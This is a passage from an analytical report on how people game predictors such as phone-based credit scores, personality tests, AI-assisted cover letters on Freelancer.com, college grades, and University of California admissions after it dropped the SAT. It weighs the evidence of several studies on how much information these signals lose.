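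Participants who did not know the formula often guessed wrong about how it worked. Of the estimated changes in their behaviour, 61% went against what the formula rewarded, compared with 26% among participants who could see it. On the income challenge, for example, participants who could not see the formula seem to have sent more texts, which lowered their predicted income. So secrecy helped in this experiment at least partly because people guessed wrong, and they might have guessed better with more practice.

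The formulas were weak predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variance in income or intelligence, so the typical error was only about 1.5% smaller than if the app had predicted the average for everybody. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much noise gaming can add than of how much information it removes from a good predictor. The model also greatly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the gaming-aware rule was much closer. The researchers suggest that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, even if it can't predict exactly how much gaming those weights would cause.

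In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they chose characteristics partly because the two methods produced sufficiently different formulas for them. Their registered plan did not include this criterion, and the average benefit may be smaller for other characteristics.

To exclude people who might have learned from the earlier challenges, the appendix also repeats the comparison using only participants whom the app had never paid for any behaviour in the formula they faced. When both rules were disclosed, the gaming-aware rule was still more accurate, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule had an error of $5.12 when hidden, so disclosure did not appear to make it worse, though the $5.12 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45. The gaming-aware rule's advantage among people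 who know the formula therefore looks more secure than the estimated 23% loss from disclosure.

An institution that can't run a long experiment might ask people to guess the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour if paid. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, however, a formula for income based on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference.

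### Retraining on the Kenyan data

Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the costs they had measured, but did not retrain a rule in the field. For income and intelligence, the standard rule came close to the gaming-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually became less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

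They also constructed a more extreme example with three predictors, in which a random half of the population could game the rule ten times as easily as the rest. The first rule had a mean squared error of about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced this to about 1,490, the next round raised it to about 4,210, and the rule was still oscillating after a thousand rounds. Predicting the average for everybody would have given an error of about 10, and the gaming-aware rule gave an error of 6.9.

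To notice the problem, the institution in this example would have to measure each new rule's error on outcomes observed after deployment, because the error on the data used to train the rule was always below 2.

Fitting the rule to all past data damped the swings, as it does in the university model, but the rule still took several rounds to settle and had a larger error than the gaming-aware rule. These comparisons assume that the institution estimated the costs correctly. Retraining doesn't require those estimates, which is a large practical advantage when nobody has measured the costs.

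### Pitches written with ChatGPT

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) studied human judges instead of a formula like the one used in Kenya. The researchers ran the experiment online in the spring and summer of 2023, with 343 people recruited to write pitches and 801 to evaluate them. Some writers applied for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others pitched business ideas in retail and education. Each writer had experience in only one of the two fields but wrote for both, so the researchers knew which pitches came from experts.

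For each field, writers wrote a pitch without help and could then use ChatGPT to improve it. Evaluators with experience hiring or investing in the field each read eight pitches and estimated the probability that each writer had relevant experience. They knew which pitches the writers had produced with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT raised the average rating of the pitches slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings more alike. The evaluators' average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT, but they were less sure who the experts were when it was used. They would also pay a little more for further information, such as a background check ($39 instead of $37).

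Cowgill and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 4–9%, which may overstate it. The 4% is the rise in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% is the rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gives extra weight to changes among small errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could be chance. With ChatGPT, evaluators were less often confidently right (19% of judgments instead of 22%), but also slightly less often confidently wrong (16% instead of 17%). They had little accuracy to lose, since answering "50%" for every writer would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than theirs in either condition.

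The effect on evaluators' accuracy also depended on who gained most from ChatGPT. Overall, the tool seems to have improved non-experts' pitches slightly more than experts' (p = 0.072), which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, it helped experts more, and evaluators became more accurate. The researchers suggest that these experts knew their field's English terms and could use them to direct the chatbot. This fits the university model, in which inflation can make a score more informative if the people who inflate it most are also the most able.

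Two features of the design make it hard to generalize the size of the effect. The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra time. Evaluators also knew when a writer had used ChatGPT, whereas employers on the platform studied in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) could not see this.

### Faking personality tests

Psychologists have studied gaming in hiring for much longer, because many employers give applicants personality questionnaires. An applicant who reads "I always finish what I start" can easily guess which answer the employer wants. Psychologists agree that people can fake these tests, but disagree about how much real applicants fake them and whether it matters.

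In the simplest experiments, researchers tell people to answer a personality test honestly on one occasion and as an ideal applicant would on another, or give the two instructions to different groups. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled such experiments in *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates*. People told to look good raised their scores on the main traits by roughly half to nine tenths of a standard deviation, though this shows only what people can do when asked.

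Real applicants appear to exaggerate less. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland et al., 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants, such as current employees. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. Because the two groups were different people, some of the gap may reflect real differences in personality. Employers may also have hired the current employees partly for these traits, in which case the comparison understates how much applicants exaggerate.

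Retest studies avoid this difficulty by testing the same people twice, but their results conflict. In *Do Applicants Fake?*, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007) had applicants retake the test with instructions to answer honestly. They concluded that 30–50% had inflated their scores when applying, enough to change the ranking of applicants. In *Personality Measurement, Faking, and Employment Selection*, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) studied 5,266 people who were rejected for a job and took the same test when they reapplied six months later. These applicants had an obvious reason to present themselves better the second time, yet no more than 5.2% improved on any scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise.

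Hogan and colleagues concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring. Their sample is far larger than Griffith and colleagues', and the stakes were real both times applicants were tested. But the study has no honest score for comparison, and an applicant who exaggerated equally both times would show no change, so it can rule out only an increase in faking after a rejection.

The best argument for the tests is that distorted answers seem to do little harm to their predictive validity. Hough and colleagues (1990) found that American soldiers could distort their answers when told to, but that in normal use, the scores of soldiers who seemed to have done so still predicted performance about as well as other soldiers' scores. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) pooled many studies and found that correcting for *social desirability*, a tendency to give flattering answers, left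 validity almost unchanged. Exaggeration may carry some useful information, because a person who knows what an employer wants to hear may also be good at dealing with customers and managers.

Critics reply that social desirability scales are poor detectors of faking, because some people who give flattering answers really are unusually conscientious or calm. If so, correcting for the scale doesn't remove the faking, and finding the same validity after the correction proves little. In an experiment by Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton (2003), people with an incentive to score well were overrepresented among the highest scorers, and their scores predicted performance less well, mainly at the top of the range.

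Both sides could be largely right, because the correlation across all applicants can barely change even when who gets hired changes a lot. Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.20 with job performance, and half the applicants then add one standard deviation to their scores, regardless of their true personality or ability. The average inflation is 0.5, close to what Birkeland and colleagues found for conscientiousness, but the correlation falls only to 0.18. A researcher comparing honest with partly faked scores would need more than 15,000 people in each group to detect this difference reliably.

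But if the employer hires the top 10%, the fakers get 87% of the jobs, and an honest applicant's chance falls from 10% to 2.6%. The employer still keeps about nine tenths of the benefit of testing, because the people it hires have an average honest score of 1.59, compared with 1.75 if nobody had faked. Evidence that validity is intact may therefore reassure the employer, but it does not show that the ranking is fair to honest applicants.

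### Small stakes and little time

The Kenyan participants earned $3 to $4 on average in the challenges where they knew the rule. This is close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but far less than the value of a job or a university place. Since inflation grows with the reward, a predictor that works when the reward is small may fail when it is large. Larger rewards could also make new methods worthwhile, such as paying someone else to use the phone, and cost estimates from low-stakes experiments would not include these methods.

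Participants also had little time to learn. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the phase that tested complete formulas ran for eight weeks, with a break over Christmas. The researchers prevented people who had seen a formula from later facing a hidden version for the same characteristic. The swindler with the 30 SIM cards, by contrast, had several months to study one lender. There was also no time for anyone to set up a business selling advice, as test-preparation companies do. Such a business could make gaming ability more equal if everybody used it, which would damage the predictor less, or less equal if only some applicants could afford it.

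Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011) observed a method of faking spread at a large company that used an online personality test to choose managers. A rumour went round that candidates should pick only the most extreme answers. More candidates did so over time, especially those who had already failed once.

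## Hiring: cover letters before and after cheap writing

Online freelancers compete for real money over many years, so their applications can show how a predictor fares outside a short experiment with small rewards. Although freelancers have always known that employers read their cover letters, the letters on one large platform still helped employers find good workers until language models let applicants write a well-tailored letter with almost no effort. A model from 1973 explains why the letters stayed useful for so long and then suddenly stopped being useful.

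### How a rewarded signal can stay informative

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asks when an employer can learn about applicants from a characteristic they can change. In the main example, some applicants would produce 1 for the employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. All of them can acquire education, which adds nothing to what they produce. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

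Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn 1 more, so they get none. A more productive applicant has to spend only 0.75 to earn 1 more, so they get exactly 1.5 units. The employer then finds that everyone with education produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1, as it assumed when it set the pay.

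All the education in this example is gaming, because it raises the predictor without changing the outcome. Yet education still predicts productivity perfectly, even though everyone knows that the employer rewards it. The prediction depends on that reward, since nobody would get any education if the employer paid everyone the same. So not every measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to collapse", which leaves room for such cases.

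The signal stays informative because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both groups *y*, everyone would meet any threshold below 1 and nobody would meet one above 1, so education would never separate them. In Spence's example the most productive people are also the best at gaming, whereas in the university model gaming ability was unrelated to academic ability and made the scores less informative.

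Spence also describes what this report calls retraining. The employer's beliefs determine the wages on offer, applicants respond to the wages, and the performance of the people hired confirms or corrects the beliefs. With any education threshold between 1 and 2, the results match the employer's beliefs, so there are infinitely many stable rules, all equally accurate. Higher thresholds are worse for productive applicants, who each pay 0.55 for education at a threshold of 1.1 and 0.95 at 1.9, but an employer who starts with the higher one will never see data that give a reason to lower it. If half the applicants belong to each group, everybody would be better off without the signal. The employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5, whereas with a threshold of 1.5 the productive applicants keep only 1.25 after paying for their education.

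Now suppose a new tool cuts both groups' costs to a tenth. Everyone meets the old threshold, and the employer finds that they produce 1.5 on average. A threshold between 10 and 20 would separate the groups again, but only if people can keep increasing the signal, and a letter can only fit a job advertisement so closely. If the tool makes the signal free for everyone, no threshold will separate the groups.

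### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs such as building a website, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They wanted to know whether writing a proposal specifically for a job helped a worker get it, and whether workers who did so were more likely to do the job well.

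A language model graded each proposal on nine criteria, scoring each one 0, 1 or 2. Five criteria measured tailoring, such as whether the worker had evidently read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four measured general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring criteria counted double, and a proposal scored zero on all five if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a sample that people also graded, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

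Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better on this scale improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers cared mainly about tailoring. An improvement of one standard deviation on the five tailoring criteria alone was worth about $27, compared with about $7 for the four general criteria.

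| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut worth as much as a reputation one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion with 3 more points of score | +4.7 percentage points | +0.8 (could be zero) |

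The last row compares workers who won the job and had similar reputations, bids, arrival times and countries. Before ChatGPT, those who wrote better proposals were more likely to finish the job and earn the top rating. Afterwards, Galdin and Silbert found no detectable relation. Proposal scores were more spread out than before, but the differences no longer helped predict who would do the job well.

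The platform's click records, which show when each worker opened a job post and when they applied, suggest why. Before ChatGPT, the average gap was only a minute and a half, and proposals that took longer were better tailored, even among applications by the same person. Doubling the time was associated with a chance of five-star completion about 3.5 percentage points higher before ChatGPT and 3.2 points higher afterwards, so that relation barely changed. But the link between time and tailoring no longer held, and among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower on tailoring.

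This illustrates what Haavelmo meant by autonomy. The relation between tailoring and good work was derived from two others, and it failed when one of them did. Employers cannot use the surviving relation because they cannot see how long an applicant spent on the letter.

The comparison is complicated because only workers whom employers hired have outcomes. Someone hired despite a generic proposal probably had some other strength, which makes proposals look less predictive than they are. But this distortion should have been larger in the earlier period, when employers relied more on proposals, so it can't easily explain the decline. A more serious problem is that the two periods differ in other ways. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the platform rose from about 13% to 21%.

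### The launch of a writing tool

Cui and colleagues used data from the same platform to study one event. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer, which generates a cover letter for a job with one click, without announcing it in advance. Only workers on the Plus membership plan or a more expensive one could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The study covers 5.8 million bids over eight months on jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

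The researchers measured tailoring by the overlap in vocabulary between letter and advertisement, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change among workers who gained access to the tool with the change over the same months among workers who did not. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many workers with access seldom used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations.

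The design assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the launch. This is doubtful because OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, on 14 March, and the groups may have adopted it at different rates. The workers with access were far more active, sending about 19 bids in a typical active week compared with 2. Cui and colleagues allow for GPT-4 having affected the groups differently, but assume that the difference had levelled off within a month. The result for tailoring is fairly robust, since it would remain statistically significant even if the groups' underlying trends had diverged after the launch by a third more than they ever did before it.

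The result for callbacks is much weaker. A callback here means the employer opened a private chat with the worker. Access seems to have raised the chance of a callback by 5.2%, from a base of about 7.4 in 100, but this estimate fails the same test. Better-tailored letters may have done little to help the workers who sent them.

One reason is that the tool helped most the workers who had written the worst letters. A worker whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better tailored than average gained about half as much from access. Employers also changed how they read letters. After the launch, the relation between tailoring and job offers disappeared, and the relation between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%. The relation with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but workers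 who still tailored their letters by hand presumably lost part of the benefit too.

The 52% drop is a change over time, not a difference-in-differences estimate, because every employer saw applications from both groups and there was no unaffected market to compare with. The drop came within a month of the tool's launch and lasted, which is evidence that the tool caused it, but growing public awareness of chatbots could have contributed.

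The letters may also contain information that neither tailoring score picks up. Most workers sent the tool's draft within a minute, but the same worker's chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher with three extra minutes of editing, and the average chance was only 0.44%. Editing may not be the cause, since workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them. If it is, some careful applicants had already found a way to improve on the tool's draft and stand out.

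### What employers weigh and what predicts good work

Cui and colleagues measure only employers' decisions. When they report that letters became less "informative", they mean that tailoring explained less of who got a callback or an offer. This shows how much weight employers give to letters, but judging how much weight letters deserve would require comparing them with completed work. Employers may go on trusting a signal that has become useless, or drop one that still works.

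Galdin and Silbert found that employers' preference for better proposals weakened less than the link between better proposals and five-star completions. In 2024 a better proposal no longer predicted a five-star completion, but employers still treated it as worth a $15 price cut. Employers may have adjusted too slowly, or they may have liked tailored proposals for reasons that ratings don't reflect, such as easier communication.

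The adjustment was a kind of informal retraining, in which thousands of employers each changed what they looked for. But few employers on the platform hire repeatedly, so most had little chance to learn from results. They may instead have worked out from news about chatbots, or from seeing so many polished letters, that a tailored letter now took little effort to write. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch, and so knew what letters used to look like, reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28% among the rest.

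Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This is only partly reassuring, because these overall figures could stay the same even if different people got the work.

### A simulated market without letters

To estimate who would lose, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, as in Spence's example, more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. The researchers did not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from how much time workers chose to spend and what they bid, given how employers responded. They estimated that proposals had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. That figure partly reflects the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than the completion records.

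They then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and revealed nothing. Employers could still see each worker's price, reputation, country and time of arrival. In the simulation, they hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers could no longer use proposals to stand out, and they also tended to have higher costs, so they did badly once price mattered more. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lost the most, at 24%.

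Even so, the share of jobs filled fell only from 40.9% to 40.2%. In a real market, who gets hired could therefore change a lot while the totals hardly moved. Employers as a group lost nothing in the simulation, because a 5% drop in the average winning bid made up for the weaker workers. Workers' total gains from trade fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time writing.

### Falling back on reputation

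In the real market, employers turned to workers' records. The platform gives each worker a reputation score based on past jobs and reviews, and lists applications mainly in that order. Employers see the reviews and the ranking but not the score. Cui and colleagues found that the relation between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22% after the tool arrived. The relation with final offers did not change detectably, so employers seem to have used reputation mostly to decide whom to talk to. Over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied, the value of a standard deviation of reputation rose from $28 to $46. Some of that increase may have occurred simply because employers had twice as many applications and relied more on the order of the list.

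Reputation was a sensible choice because it still clearly predicted five-star completion after ChatGPT was released. It also meets Spence's condition fairly well, since people who do good work earn good reviews more easily. But it did not replace the information that the letters had provided. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible traits explain only about 3% of the variation in the kind of ability that proposals used to signal.

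The completion data give a rough idea of how much retraining could recover. Before ChatGPT, a formula fitted to proposals, reputation, bids, arrival times and countries explained 4.8% of the variation in five-star completion among the workers hired. Refitted to the later data, the same kind of formula explained 2.9%. The refit correctly gives almost no weight to proposals, but it can't replace the information they used to provide. The later figure comes from only 1,659 jobs, and range restriction may again make it too low, because employers who choose by reputation hire workers with similar reputations.

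Newcomers are the most likely to be harmed by the change. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better could almost make up for a reputation one standard deviation lower. By 2024, it could make up for only about a third as much. Workers with no reviews need a job to get them, and the proposal, the one part of their application that didn't depend on past jobs, has lost much of its value. Their main alternative is to work for low pay. Galdin and Silbert infer from their model that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to win a job, and attribute this to the value of building a reputation.

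Neither study measured how often newcomers got work before and after, so this harm is an inference from the weights. Employers are also unlikely to discover it, because an employer who stops hiring newcomers won't find out how good they were. Spence points out that when a group stays out of a market, employers get no data about it, so nothing corrects their beliefs.

Employers on Freelancer.com can also replace cover letters with other evidence unusually easily, because reviews of past work appear beside every application. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and university applicants may have no comparable record, so employers and admissions officers would have less evidence to use instead.

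### College grades

For graduates without a work history, a grade-point average is the nearest thing to a reputation score. The share of employers using it in hiring rose from 37% in 2023 to 42% more recently, according to National Association of Colleges and Employers figures reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in the blog The Dangerous Economist (2026). But students can use the same tools for coursework as for cover letters.

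Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, with about 507,000 enrolments in the autumn terms from 2018 to 2025. He measured each course's exposure to AI by the share of writing and coding tasks in its autumn 2022 syllabus, which the university had published before ChatGPT existed. He compared how grades changed in more and less exposed courses.

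The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a fully exposed course, one consisting entirely of writing and coding, than in a course with neither. That is about 30% of the 2022 average share, and a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima described it as about 30% more As in exposed classes. But hardly any courses are fully exposed. At the average exposure of 24%, the estimate implies a rise of about 3 points. The share of As across all the courses rose from 44% to 48%.

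If grades rose because students learned more with AI's help, or because stronger students moved into these courses, they should also have risen in courses where exams count for most. Chirikov found almost no effect in courses that gave little weight to homework (about 2 points at full exposure), but an effect of about 18 points in courses that gave it more weight. This is good evidence that AI was doing some of the homework. Courses with many oral presentations also showed no significant rise, but this is weaker evidence because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for writing and coding.

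In the university model, equal inflation did no harm because it kept applicants in the same order. But real grades have a ceiling. A student who already earned an A can't rise further, so helping everyone equally brings the other students closer to that student. The standard deviation of grades within courses fell from 0.74 grade points in 2022 to 0.66 in 2025, and it fell more in exposed courses.

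The researchers did not follow the students into jobs, so the study shows how grades changed but not how well they now predict job performance. A grade earned with AI could still be relevant to a job in which graduates will use the same tools. But an employer who wants to know whether someone can write or program without AI should probably give more weight to courses with supervised exams, if the transcript is enough to identify them.

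### What employers are turning to

Employers outside the freelance platforms have less information about applicants and more applications to read. The average opening drew 116 applications in 2022 and 244 in 2025, according to figures from Greenhouse, a hiring software company, reported in Black Enterprise's *Your AI-Generated Resume Could Be Hurting Your Job Search* (2026). Tom's Guide's *AI can find the words, not the experience* cites a survey by HireVue, another vendor, in which 64% of candidates said they used AI for cover letters.

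Recruiters may already be discounting letters written with AI. Four economists at Tilburg University had job seekers write letters with or without ChatGPT and asked recruiters from companies such as Philips and Rabobank to judge them. IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026) reports that the assisted letters scored higher but brought no more invitations to interview. AI improved the standard parts of a letter but left the applicant's stated motivation, which recruiters often care about most, largely unchanged. The economists estimate that wider use of AI could make matches between workers and employers about 1% worse. That is much smaller than the changes in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, though it measures something different.

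Some help with writing seems harmless. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers find work without making employers less satisfied. Correct spelling makes an application easier to read, whereas a tailored letter was valuable partly because it took effort to write.

Entrepreneur's *This Is the ‘Absolutely Crucial’ Way to Land a Job*, which relays a 2026 Bloomberg report, describes recruiters turning to live timed tests, professional networks and personal recommendations. Live tests should meet Spence's condition, because a supervised task is again harder for people who lack the skill. But much of the enthusiasm comes from companies that sell the tests, and the article offers no data on whether people who pass do better work. Recommendations favour applicants who already have contacts. The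 director of a business school's careers centre advises that somebody at the company should know an applicant's name before they apply, which is hard for an outsider to arrange.

Certificates are another substitute, which fits the retreat to credentials that Qian and Yu predict. In the hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters favoured candidates who listed AI skills, and a short certificate in AI could make up for a missing bachelor's degree. Recruiters gave credit for these skills even when candidates had only claimed them, and adding a claim to a résumé takes no more effort than generating a tailored paragraph now does. The experiment measured recruiters' preferences, so it can't show whether the candidates they favoured would have done the job better.

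## Admissions: school grades at the University of California

The University of California, a public system with nine undergraduate campuses, came to rely more on school grades after it chose to drop test scores, much as employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation after cover letters lost their value. In May 2020 the university's governing board, the Regents, voted to phase out the SAT and ACT, the standardized tests that American colleges use in admissions. Board members worried that the tests were unfair to students of colour and to poorer students. A court injunction later that year forced the university to stop using the tests sooner than planned, and the students who entered in 2021 were the first it admitted without considering scores.

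The vote went against the advice of the faculty's own Standardized Testing Task Force. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Citing 'severe' math deficits, UC faculty demand a return to SAT tests* (2026), the task force had found that test scores predicted performance at the university better than school grades did, and that using them could help applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds.

Grades then counted for more, although the university gives them no fixed weight. Its readers judge grades, essays and circumstances together and give each applicant one overall score. At UC San Diego, the correlation between that score and an applicant's grade rank within their high school rose from 0.72 for 2020 to 0.79 for 2021 and 0.81 for 2024, according to the campus's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025).

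Between 2020 and 2025, the number of San Diego entrants below high school level in mathematics rose nearly thirtyfold, reaching about one in eight of all entrants. One in twelve entrants were below even middle school level, a share the workgroup first gave as one in eight and later corrected. Little of this showed in their school transcripts. In 2024, over a quarter of the students in the lowest mathematics course had a perfect 4.0 average in high school mathematics. Of those below middle school level, 94% had gone beyond the mathematics courses the university requires, and 42% had completed precalculus or calculus. Across entrants, mathematics grades correlated with placement at only about 0.25.

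Grades seem to have become much less informative when the university relied on them more, as Goodhart's law would predict. But Goodhart's law may not be the full explanation, because the placement figures are harder to interpret than the headlines suggested and several other things happened in the same years.

### What the placement figures measure

New students who need mathematics for their degree take a placement exam unless they can show other evidence of their level, such as an SAT score. The weakest students go into Math 2. Until 2023 this course covered gaps in high school mathematics. From autumn 2024 it covered grades 1 to 8, and the high school material moved to a new course, Math 3B. The counts in the table come from the UC San Diego Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*.

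| Autumn | Entrants | Math 2 | Math 2 or 3B | Any course below calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,997 | 48 (0.8%) | 48 (0.8%) | 864 (14.4%) |
| 2020 | 6,449 | 32 (0.5%) | 32 (0.5%) | 897 (13.9%) |
| 2021 | 7,516 | 191 (2.5%) | 191 (2.5%) | 1,517 (20.2%) |
| 2022 | 6,551 | 390 (6.0%) | 390 (6.0%) | 1,852 (28.3%) |
| 2023 | 6,992 | 490 (7.0%) | 490 (7.0%) | 1,891 (27.0%) |
| 2024 | 7,319 | 528 (7.2%) | 916 (12.5%) | 1,576 (21.5%) |
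| 2025 | 7,799 | 665 (8.5%) | 921 (11.8%) | 1,283 (16.5%) |

The thirtyfold rise, from 32 to 921, starts from an unusually low year, and the two figures reflect different standards. In autumn 2023, 34% of the students in one of the precalculus courses failed, so the department raised the course's entry requirement. Many students who would previously have started in precalculus went into Math 3B instead. The department says this was the main reason the remedial group grew from 490 to 916 in one year.

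Just Equations, an advocacy group that opposes bringing the tests back, argues in *Gazing at vs. Bridging the Math Preparation Gap* that the higher bar and a new ban on calculators in the exam would each have increased remedial placements even if students were no weaker. The department agrees about the bar but thinks the ban had little effect, because the number of students placed below calculus fell in the year it began.

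The rise from 2020 to 2022 is better evidence of a real decline. The department did not change its placement practices in those years, yet Math 2 grew twelvefold and the share of entrants below calculus doubled. The decline may still be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The workgroup thinks that far fewer students had to take the exam when most had an SAT score, so some who would once have started in precalculus because of their score may now have started in a lower course.

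### Goodhart's law and its rivals

If Goodhart's law is the explanation, grades became a worse guide to mathematical preparation because the university gave them more weight. The workgroup's correlation of 0.25 can't show this by itself, since there is no comparable figure from before 2021.

Range restriction also makes the correlation lower than it would be among applicants. San Diego had chosen its entrants largely on grades, and the grade scale has a maximum. At Berkeley, the median high school average of Californians admitted for 2025 was 3.96, according to the UC Office of the President's *Nonresident Student Admission Legislative Report* (2026). If grades varied twice as much among San Diego's applicants as among its entrants, a correlation of 0.25 among entrants would correspond to about 0.46 among applicants.

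The pandemic can explain some of the increase in students who needed remedial courses, but range restriction can't. California's eleventh-grade test results fell in 2022 and have not fully recovered. Schools also graded more leniently or moved to pass/fail marks. The pandemic therefore lowered preparation and raised grades just as the university stopped looking at test scores.

Grades had been rising for years before the new policy, so it can't have started the trend, though it may have sped it up. The task force was already worried about grade inflation in 2020. The share of the university's entrants with a high school average of 4.0 or more, counting extra points for advanced courses, rose from 52% in 2015 to 66% in 2025, according to the Daily Bruin's *Grades in introductory math classes are declining across the UC, data shows* (2026). Students were also taking less mathematics. A study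 by Michal Kurlaender of UC Davis found that 95% of the university's entrants from California public schools had taken precalculus or calculus in 2017, but only 83% in 2024. That decline also began before the pandemic and the end of testing.

In 2022 San Diego also doubled its intake from California's high-need public schools, where more than 75% of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care. Of the 199 extra students in Math 2 that year, 159 came from these schools. By 2025, one in three students from these schools needed a remedial course, up from one in eight in 2021.

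But the remedial group from all other schools also grew, from 85 students in 2021 to 429 in 2025. If high-need schools had supplied the same share of entrants in 2025 as in 2021, and each group had placed as it did in 2025, the remedial courses would have had about 766 students instead of 921. The changed mix of schools accounts for only about a fifth of the growth since 2021. Worse results within both groups and the higher bar of 2024 account for the rest.

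The other campuses are a useful comparison because they dropped the tests at the same time and recruited from the same state during the same pandemic. When San Diego's mathematics department surveyed them, about half of the department heads estimated that the number of entrants unready for precalculus had doubled since 2019, and about half estimated that it had tripled. San Diego's number rose nineteenfold between 2019 and 2024. If it had only tripled, about 144 students would have needed remedial courses in 2024 instead of 916. So most of San Diego's increase probably has local causes. But the department heads' estimates are rough, the campuses use different exams, and Berkeley had not previously enforced any placement test.

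The survey can't show how much of the twofold or threefold rise came from the pandemic, older grade inflation or the end of testing, because all the campuses experienced all three. To isolate the effect of putting more weight on grades, a researcher could compare California with a state such as Florida, which went through the same pandemic but whose public universities kept the tests. The researcher would compare grades in each state with a test that plays no part in admissions, before and after 2021. Goodhart's law predicts that grades would rise faster relative to the test in California, especially at schools that send many students to the university. If grades rose just as fast in Florida, the extra weight would be an unlikely cause. Reyes and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Brazil, but the San Diego workgroup had data from only one campus.

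Another possible explanation is simpler and does not involve any change in grades. A university that drops one of two predictors selects less accurately even if the other predicts as well as before. In the university model, the best formula using both the test and the interview has an error of 0.33, while the test alone has an error of 0.5. San Diego's mathematics department has found for over twenty years that the SAT mathematics score predicts placement better than anything else it knows about a student, so losing the score could have made selection much less accurate.

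This is less convincing for San Diego because, according to a footnote in the workgroup's report, the campus never used scores "in a robust manner" for admissions, even when applicants had to submit them. Dropping a predictor that hardly affected decisions shouldn't change the intake much, unless the requirement had put weaker students off applying. Applications from Californians to the university as a whole did grow by 18% between 2020 and 2024.

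The evidence supports less than the headlines claimed. High school mathematics grades are a poor guide to which San Diego entrants need remedial mathematics, and grade inflation has probably made them worse. It is still unknown whether they got worse because the university relied on them more.

### Grades still predict other things

Across the whole university, high school grades seem to have kept their predictive power. Kurlaender found "no decline in the predictive power of the high school GPA" over the last 15 years. The UC Office of the President's *Admission Outcomes and Student Performance* (2025) reports that high school grades became a stronger predictor of first-year grades after the university dropped the tests.

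Selection may partly explain that last result. In the university model, the test looked less useful among admitted students when the university also selected on an interview. Dropping the SAT could similarly have made grades look more useful without making them more informative.

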